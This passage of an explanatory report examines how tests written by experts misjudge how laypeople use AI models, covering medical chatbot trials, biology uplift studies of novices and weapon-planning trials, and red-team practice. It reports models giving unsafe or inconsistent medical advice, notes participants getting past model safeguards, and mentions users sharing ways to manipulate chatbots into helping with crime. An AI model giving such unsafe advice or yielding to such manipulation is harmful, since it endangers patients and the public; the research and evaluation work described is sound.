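The gap between 95% and 34% for naming conditions probably exaggerates the difference between the models alone and the people using them. An answer needed only one correct condition to count, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that listed five possibilities would have had more chances to be right. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because each answer had to be a single option. The models alone were right 56% of the time on average, at least 12 percentage points more than the people using them. For Llama 3, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

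Models also outperform the public by less at choosing care than at naming conditions. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right 58% to 76% of the time and laypeople 47% to 62%. Even a user who told the model every fact and followed its advice exactly might therefore make only modestly better decisions.

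The Oxford participants weren't ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone in real pain has more reason to be careful than someone earning £2.25 for a survey, and can answer questions about symptoms that the scenario doesn't mention. But the participants could read a doctor's clear description of the symptoms, whereas real patients have to describe their own, perhaps while frightened.

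### Where the information went missing

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues checked whether the model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each chat. GPT-4o did so in 66% of its chats, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. The average, about 69%, is 26 points lower than the models' average when given the full scenario, which suggests that the models often didn't get the facts they needed. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chat and the participant's final answer. The split between these two drops is approximate because participants could also name conditions the model hadn't mentioned.

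The models suggested about two conditions per chat, and only 34% of their suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were on the lists, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Laypeople may find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), they rated three chatbots about equally, while doctors saw clear differences.

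The researchers also read 30 chats closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

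The models also made mistakes. In two chats, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. The trial was open only to people in the UK, but a model gave another participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants recovered from the model's mistakes. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right answer.

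In one case, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

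One of those small words was "suddenly", which only the second person used. A sudden, severe headache is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, so the first message lacked an important medical fact. A doctor writing up the case would almost certainly include it, and a doctor talking to the first patient would have asked how the headache began. The patient didn't know to mention this and GPT-4o didn't ask, though it should still have recognised the danger from the other symptoms.

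### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with its users' scores in the study. The models scored higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%.

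The exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard, so developers could not correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. A more basic problem is that an exam question contains all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. It tests whether the model knows the medicine, but not whether the model can get the facts from a patient or explain its answer clearly enough for the patient to act on it.

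Simulated patients should come closer, because the model being tested has to hold a conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o the scenarios, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the human participants' rates. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

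The simulation also didn't identify the hardest scenarios. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. This is likely because telling a model to act as if it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. It may still mention the symptoms that matter and pick out the right diagnosis when it appears.

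This result concerns one simulated patient built from a 2024 model, and better ones may be possible. Researchers still use simulated patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a test of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in which another language model played every patient. Using the same model for every patient makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well any of the nine would serve the public.

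### One rash, described twice

A case can change a lot before a model sees it. In a harmless example, a doctor might write: "A 34-year-old woman has had an itchy red rash on her left wrist for three weeks, confined to the skin under a metal watch that she bought a month ago. It faded when she left the watch off for a week and came back when she wore it again. She has no fever and no rash elsewhere."

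The patient might type: "itchy red patch on my arm for weeks, moisturiser not helping, is it ringworm??"

| | Doctor's description | Patient's message |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Left wrist, only under the watch | "My arm" |
| Duration | Three weeks | "Weeks" |
| Recent change | New metal watch | Lost |
| What makes it better or worse | Fades without the watch, returns with it | Lost |
| Symptoms she doesn't have | No fever, no rash elsewhere | Lost |
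| Treatment tried | Not mentioned | Moisturiser |
| Patient's own theory | Not mentioned | Ringworm |

The doctor's description makes it almost obvious that the patient is allergic to a metal in the watch, probably nickel. But ringworm is a reasonable guess from the patient's message, so a model might suggest an antifungal cream, and she would keep wearing the watch.

The patient knows all the lost facts and could state them without technical terms, but she doesn't know that they matter. Rewriting the doctor's description in everyday English would therefore imitate her message poorly, because it would keep the facts she left out.

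Finding those facts is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. For 66 of the patients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and hearing the patient's account matched their final diagnosis. A test that provides a finished case description therefore starts after a doctor has done much of the diagnosing.

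### Keeping the facts and changing the words

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of wording. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. They phrased each question both positively (such as "Does this treatment work?") and negatively (such as "Does this treatment not work?"). They then used another model to check whether the two answers gave the same conclusion from the evidence.

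When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. Framing therefore added about four percentage points to the 24% disagreement found when the question stayed the same. The effect was larger in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%.

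Technical language made no significant difference. Answers to pairs of identical questions agreed 76.1% of the time when the questions used technical language and 75.5% when they used plain language. In one example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

This is limited good news for patients who don't know the jargon. Yun and colleagues measured whether answers agreed with each other, not whether they were correct. They also compared plain questions only with other plain questions, so a model could have consistently answered plain questions differently from technical ones without lowering either figure. And they gave the models the right evidence, so the models didn't have to work out what to look up from a vague question.

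Yun and colleagues cite other work in which wording mattered more. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) found that changes in tone, grammar and signs of the patient's background shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4 that searched for sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of the public's questions. It did better on questions from medical experts, though experts probably also ask about different things.

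*Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of ear, nose and throat cases that compared doctors' and patients' wording more directly. The original paper appeared in the journal *Otolaryngology*. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the cases of 80 outpatients from two university hospitals, plus 40 published cases, in both formal medical terms and lay language. Two specialists graded the replies. The models did worse with lay language on medical history, symptoms and the main diagnosis (all p < 0.001).

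Yesil writes that patients' descriptions "slash" accuracy, but gives no figure for the drop. A low p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure its size. The summary's most dramatic numbers, 54.6% and 28.7%, are the rates of correct diagnosis for moderately difficult and complex cases, so they measure the effect of difficulty. Yesil refers to both "raw patient descriptions" and queries "written in lay language", so it is unclear whether patients wrote them. If the researchers rewrote the cases themselves, they may have kept facts that patients would have omitted, and the true drop could be larger.

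The form of the question may change which model looks best. In tests by Ma and colleagues (2026) on cases of low back pain, ChatGPT 5.1 reasoned better than DeepSeek V3.2 when given a structured case description, but DeepSeek made more accurate preliminary diagnoses when given only the patient's main complaint. A hospital that chose a chatbot for its patients by comparing scores on doctors' write-ups could pick the wrong one.

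However, most answers are still sound when ordinary people word the questions. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 competition at an American university, in which 34 students and staff put 212 real or imagined health questions to four models. Doctors judged 76% of the answers valid and 67% to carry little risk of harm. These figures are rough, because some participants posed as medical professionals and only one doctor rated each answer, but they are similar to the share of Oxford chats in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. The doctors' ratings don't show whether the person who asked would have acted on the right part of the answer.

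### What newer models change

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the trial, concludes that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Results from 2024 models can't establish that for the ones people use now. Bean and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether users will benefit or the gap will grow.

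Newer models could plausibly help at both points where information went missing. They could ask good questions to recover facts the patient left out, and give a single clear recommendation so the patient has less to choose between.

Hua and colleagues looked for this behaviour in July 2026, using three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Doctors wrote four cases, each starting with a short, vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". The dangerous facts came out only in later messages. In 8 of the 12 first replies, the model asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was. When the patient later proposed something unsafe, such as sleeping off a possible diabetic emergency, the models objected 8 times out of 9.

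But 9 of the 12 first replies also gave advice on home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. One patient, who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. None of the models began by asking this patient about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that early advice isn't always unsafe, and the replies usually included warning signs. The risk is that someone who feels ill reads the part about bland food and closes the chat.

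The researchers then added a general instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave home treatment advice too early. So part of the problem seems to come from how developers set up their products, and they could fix that part without a more knowledgeable model. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. With four cases and one run of each, these results can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

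ChatGPT Health, a health product for the public, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for treatment at home, according to a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues cited in *CARE-Bench*. Hua and colleagues report that its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played the symptoms down.

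These figures come from written cases and aren't error rates for real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests affects how often models appear to fail. Chang and colleagues had found the same with benchmark questions.

The size of the gap for today's users is unknown, and only trials with people can show how much newer models have helped. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, more than Oxford's trial, to compare an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. It ended in July 2025, so like Oxford's it predates the current models. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which was still recruiting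 in 2026, compares a standard chatbot with a structured one designed for people who leave out symptoms or misread the advice.

### Whether doctors could have foreseen it

The Oxford trial is strong evidence that expert-written tests can overstate how reliable a model is for laypeople. It isn't evidence that experts fail to anticipate how laypeople use a model, because nobody asked doctors to predict what participants would type or how well they would do. The studies of wording have the same limitation.

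Doctors probably could have predicted much of it. Bean and colleagues, some of whom are doctors, describe the higher exam scores as expected and point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The doctors working with Hua wrote vague, misspelled messages when a study called for them. Most doctors also deal with novices every day, as usability specialists do. A simpler explanation for the use of so many exam questions is that they already exist in large numbers, they have agreed answers, and a program can mark them in minutes.

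However, a doctor can know that patients leave things out and still be wrong about which things. The mathematics teachers made a similar mistake about the equals sign. Nobody has checked whether the vague messages in Hua's study resemble what patients with those conditions would write, or whether doctors would have guessed that someone with a sudden headache might not mention that it was sudden.

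Bean and colleagues have published the scenarios and participants' chats from the Oxford study, so researchers could directly test whether doctors anticipate what patients leave out. They could give the ten scenarios to doctors who hadn't seen the results, ask them to write the first message they would expect from a patient, and count how many of the participants' actual omissions the doctors anticipated. They could also ask the doctors which scenarios participants would get wrong most often. Omissions that all the doctors missed would point to a blind spot.

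## Biology tests written by experts and the novices they stand for

Most biology tests of AI models involve no novices, even when the worry is that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Drawing conclusions about novices from a comparison with specialists requires several assumptions, which researchers have only recently begun to test.

### How virologists built the test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the group made the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio wanted to measure how well AI systems help with practical laboratory work, which textbook questions mostly don't test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often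 with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

Other specialists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology it judged too hazardous.

SecureBio had virologists answer only questions in the areas they had named as their strengths. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024, more than a year before the results appeared.

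The virologists' score looks very low partly because the marking is harsh. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a question may list ten possible answers, of which one to five are right. People get the mark only if they identify all the right ones. With this kind of marking, a fairly modest advantage on each possible answer can double the score. Suppose every question had five statements to judge true or false, and people judged each one independently. Someone right about 74% of the statements would get 22% of the questions, like the virologists, while someone right about 85% would get 44%, like o3.

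The official answers are also the consensus of a few virologists, so a specialist who disagrees with them gets no credit. SecureBio had expected individual experts to be better at identifying that consensus. It thinks the models do well because they have learned from the writings of many specialists.

### From beating experts to helping novices

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published the same week, used the test's results to warn that AI could turn amateurs into "capable threat actors". It reasoned that a few hundred virologists from top programmes had these skills, that language models could now make those skills available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the risk of a deliberate release would therefore grow by orders of magnitude. The commentary concedes that no freely available model could yet make and release a lethal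 virus for a user with no expertise. But its reasoning about the risk assumes that everyone who can use a model gains the model's skill.

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that asking such detailed questions takes a good deal of expertise. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only a specialist could help. It says the test covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

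This is a prediction by experts about where beginners will get stuck, and the algebra teachers got that kind of prediction wrong. The virologists may still be right, since they supervise students and see many of them fail. But when SecureBio published the test, it had not yet compared the prediction with what beginners do. It said follow-up studies would examine whether AI improved results in real laboratories.

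A professional baker writing a similar test might describe a loaf that spread sideways in the oven, give the flour type, water proportion and rising time, and ask what went wrong. A model that answered well would help another baker. But a beginner might never get that far because he killed the yeast with hot water, a mistake the baker didn't think worth including in the test. The baker's test would be good evidence about beginners only if they ran into the problems it covers, could describe them well enough, and could carry out the advice.

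Novices may also fail to notice a problem. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that written instructions often call for handling a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the sample. A novice may ruin the sample without knowing why, and can then tell the model only that the experiment failed. Olvera considers it an open question whether even SecureBio's test captures enough of this unwritten knowledge to predict what people can do. A reader who has handled DNA commented that the essay is exaggerated because most of the work needs only basic coordination.

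The choice of questions limits what we can learn about beginners from the score. SecureBio reasonably dropped questions that non-experts could answer from the web, since a model adds little to a search engine there. It also left out general methods such as assembling pieces of DNA, which more than four-fifths of the novices in each group failed at in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. SecureBio covers such methods in a separate test of molecular biology, but anyone who uses the virology score to judge how far a novice would get is leaving out some of the obstacles.

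Developers' reports rely on similar comparisons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a Meta model that works with computer code, reports that the model scored about the same on the molecular biology test as the median expert, who achieved 33%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates that company's model as "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download. Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to judge how much risk a release would add, but it can't show how much a novice could already do with those rivals.

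### Novices with the experts' questions in front of them

The most direct check on the inference so far is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments on eight sets of biology tasks. All of the work took place on a computer ("in silico"), and the knowledge involved could serve good or harmful ends ("dual-use").

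Ten of the participants came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film. Over two months, they took six tests with multiple-choice or written answers, alternating between using AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, with or without AI. Participants using AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude, and compare the answers.

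Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. With AI, they did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The table shows three of those four sets.

| | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
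| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but this figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level. For novices who start at 5%, the odds ratio's 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI.

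Even at the lower end, this is a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. That gap is probably wider because SecureBio had already removed the questions that non-experts could answer from the web. The result is evidence of how much AI helps with questions that are hard to look up, and the gap would probably be smaller on a more ordinary mix.

The finding that novices with AI outscored experts calls for more caution. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of test, so the experts might have scored higher with as much time. Extra time can't explain why novices did better with AI than without it, because the limit was the same in both conditions. The experts also had to work without AI, so the study can't show whether a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

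The comparison with experts also depends on the ten people who took the written and multiple-choice tests, who were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI. Zhang and colleagues say that some participants in both groups had evaluated language models or written prompts for them, and their description of the sample includes "expert red teamers". Someone who questions chatbots for a living may get much more help from them than an ordinary graduate in English would.

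More importantly, the novices were given the experts' questions. A virologist had already noticed that an experiment had failed, decided which details mattered and put the problem into words. Four-fifths of the AI users mentioned getting direct answers to key questions from the models. The study therefore shows that novices can use AI to answer specialists' questions, but not whether they would have thought to ask them.

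Even with that advantage, the novices often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored almost twice as high as the novices who could consult it. They might have done better by copying its answers, but they couldn't know which model was best. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

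Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model by itself. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a conversation with a model can work better than a single answer on open-ended problems. That may be true, but a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

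AI made no clear difference to novices' scores on a virology exercise that took up to 13 hours. They scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone a published paper that documents the method behind the exercise, and they suspect that this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. Test designers can therefore change the result a good deal by choosing what novices start with. This result is also hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

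Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models' safeguards barely hindered anyone, because they report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty with them. In the detailed results, however, this is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Some of them might never have encountered the safeguards, particularly on multiple-choice questions about standard techniques. The figure is therefore weak evidence that novices can get past safeguards when a model refuses.

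### Where the novices went wrong in the laboratory

Novices who had to ask their own questions got much less from similar models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. One explanation was that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to use it. Active Site compares the gap between tests and laboratory work to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

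Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined that explanation in November 2026 by reading the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task. Before any manual work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set and choose a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

| Participants in the AI group | |
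|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials for the task | 60 |
| First counted as choosing the correct materials | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Many of the 56 people originally counted as having made the right choice had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. That is almost twice the original rate of 21% (12 of 56), which had made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

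The original count may have been a grading error. To someone who knows the answer, an order that includes the right pieces looks like a correct choice, but a beginner may order five pieces because he doesn't know which two he needs. Whoever did the counting might equally have applied a simple rule without thinking much about what the novices understood. Either way, no one noticed the mistake until someone read the notebooks.

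Better advice would have helped, but probably not enough to make the task easy. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 85.5% that the trial's designers had assumed. Even 32% is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. These counts also exclude the internet-only group, so we can't use them to estimate how far ahead of it the AI group would have been.

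Rodriguez and colleagues also found that mid-2025 models coped much less well with poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. Specialists' test questions are carefully written, so they would not reveal this weakness. Evaluators who test only with specialists' wording could now err in the opposite direction and miss an increase in risk. If a new model is much better at working out what a confused beginner means, it could become more useful to novices without scoring any higher on experts' tests.

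### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some biosecurity researchers think evaluators already pay too much attention to novices. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that he had been worried for some time that companies were preparing for the wrong attacker. A 2024 report he co-wrote sorted possible attackers into five types, from untrained individuals to highly capable groups, and concluded that AI would help those in the middle most. The most capable groups could already do terrible things without AI, while novices would probably fail even with it. Moulange compares this with AI coding tools, which help software engineers more than they help people who have never programmed.

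Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, describes the idea as an S-shaped curve. The chance of success stays close to zero for people with little skill, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near the top, so a little help makes the most difference to people in the middle. The following figures are invented. They assume that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four, close to the odds ratio Zhang and colleagues found for test questions.

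| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Person with some training | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Team of specialists | 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points |

The person with some training gains a hundred times as much as the novice, even though the odds ratio is the same for both. A test of novices can therefore produce a large odds ratio even when the number who could do something dangerous rises very little.

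Wiblin adds that the steep part of the curve moves with the difficulty of the task. Novices gain most on an easy task, while on an extremely hard one only a state programme might be close enough to success for help to matter. This fits the two main trials fairly well, since novices gained a great deal when answering questions but little that the researchers could measure when they had to complete three laboratory tasks in a row.

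Moulange cites Anthropic's trials as evidence about people with training. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no real difference to PhD-level biologists in early 2025. Claude Opus 4 helped them more, and with Claude Opus 4.5, at the end of that year, they came close to the level Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of danger. He acknowledges that the trials are small because there are few such people to recruit. As he describes them, the trials also had no matching group of novices, so they can't show directly that trained people gain more than novices.

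The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. In the invented example, if novices and people with some training were equally likely to attempt an attack, novices would account for more of the extra successes if they outnumbered trained people by more than 100 to 1. AI Frontiers uses this kind of reasoning when it compares a few hundred virologists with hundreds of millions of users. But the required ratio depends heavily on a novice's chance of success without AI. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, novices would have to outnumber trained people by about 100,000 to 1. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance for a real weapon, so the number of novices alone can't show which group would account for more of the extra successes.

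Moulange objects to companies testing novices at the expense of people with more training, and to the assumption that novices will be the first to benefit. He isn't asking companies to stop testing novices. If he is right, failing to anticipate how complete beginners use AI would matter somewhat less for weapons risks. Specialists may also judge people with some training more accurately, since those are the people they teach and supervise.

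He also suspects that companies chose novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap. That would explain some odd choices about whom to test. An evaluator might know that a frustrated doctoral student is the greater danger and still recruit undergraduates, because 50 of them will turn up for a modest fee.

### The novice in the threat model

Evaluators can pay attention to novices without knowing what they are like. The attacker in a threat model may be a novice, but specialists usually decide what that person knows, wants and will try. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial for Amazon that tested whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended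 up with 527 participants.

The researchers worked with weapons specialists to set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. Those in the biological part needed to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. This deliberately excluded people with no relevant education. Each participant received a page about the life and motives of an imaginary attacker modelled on real cases. The researchers also assigned each participant a weapon, a target and a budget, and listed the stages that the plan had to cover.

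These choices make the 527 plans comparable, but they also prevent novices from showing which weapon they would have chosen or which stages they would have tried to avoid. If Nathan and Koedinger had told their algebra students to begin every problem by writing an equation, they would never have discovered unwinding. Even a trial with hundreds of real novices can end up measuring only how well they follow the steps an expert chose.

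The results are further evidence against inferring uplift from the quality of a model's answers. Specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. But only the plans for radiological weapons improved enough to meet the researchers' standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the improvement in a repeat test no longer met that standard.

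That standard was strict, so missing it doesn't prove that the model didn't help. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are specialists' estimates of what would have worked.

The three large trials differ in whom they count as a novice and in how much of the task the researchers had already done for participants.

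| | Who counted as a novice | What they started with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, some of them skilled with AI | Specialists' questions |
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, mostly undergraduates | A goal and a laboratory, without instructions |
| Gupta and colleagues | For most weapons, people with at least one relevant college course but no degree in the field | An attacker's profile, a weapon and a list of stages |

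Only Hong and colleagues left novices to work out for themselves how to do the tasks. A later team found that nearly half of those in that trial who requested materials for one task had used the wrong ones.

Trials of this size are rare. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. With five people in each group, if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in seven. A developer that reports no significant uplift from such a trial has learned very little about how much its model helps.

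Small trials are much better at revealing common mistakes, if someone reads the transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA task, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. If a mistake is that common, the chance that nobody makes it in a trial of ten novices is about 1 in 400.

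## Whether expert red-teamers overlook low-skill routes to harm

In the biology trials, researchers chose the task for the novices, but red-teamers have to decide for themselves what to try. This creates a particular risk that they will overlook what an unskilled attacker would do, or how a model could harm a vulnerable user, such as a child or someone in distress. Companies don't publish lists of what their red-teamers never tried, so most of the evidence is indirect.

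### What red-teamers say about their work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) conclude in *Organization Matters* that subtle harms to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release. They interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or manage its testing, using the first two interviews to refine their questions. The interviewees' products included a therapy chatbot, a bot that comments on social media posts and a teaching system for schoolchildren.

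One likely reason is that few of the testers had any research on users. When the interviewers asked whom they were protecting, one said teenagers whose mental state might suffer, another said people who easily believe what they are told, and a third said only the customers of an online shop. One tester tried to take the user's perspective as he questioned a model. He may have done this well, but testers who never meet the users can't check whether they have.

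Many of the testers also worked from lists. One split a set of keywords with three colleagues, and their discussions never went beyond it. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could give a frightened teenager terrible advice without using any word on either list.

Even a tester who noticed such a problem might have struggled to get it fixed. Red-teaming usually began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. When a harm is discovered after release, it may therefore be because nobody acted on what testers saw.

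Most of the interviewees were not domain experts either. Their average age was 26, more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, and only one took part as an outside specialist, in risk and crisis management. What they overlooked is therefore weak evidence about the effect of deep subject knowledge.

One story does resemble the expert blind spot. An engineer on the therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised his team on the questionnaires used to assess patients. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed when a chatbot sent them, and the team had to shorten them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist, but that knowledge was little help in predicting how they respond to a chatbot. This is one engineer's recollection, though, and engineers have their own reasons to think they understand the product best.

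Familiarity with the AI system can also narrow what people try. One researcher thought that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the training and become less creative. In another team, a manager told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have blocked any method that someone had described online. But copying a method from a forum takes almost no skill, so this instruction steered the testers away from what an unskilled attacker would probably try first. The instruction does no harm if the engineers have blocked all of these methods, but someone has to check that they have.

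*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* covers a different group, 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. All of them had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. A few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other research, but none had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science. One said his field needed such experts because only a professional can judge whether a model's answer about poison gas is accurate.

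The researchers in this group know a great deal about language models, but many are probably novices in the subjects they test. A toxicologist who had never heard of a jailbreak would presumably miss quite different things than they do.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. None of those tests would detect a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation with a lonely person. Ten reused existing collections of prompts and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them, so any that used the same prompts also shared the same omissions. One of the ten examined a collection with more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same few.

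Some of these researchers learned about low-skill routes from the public. One took up red-teaming after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT had helped with a crime. Another studied an online community whose anonymous members shared ways to manipulate a chatbot.

### Testers who look for the easy way in

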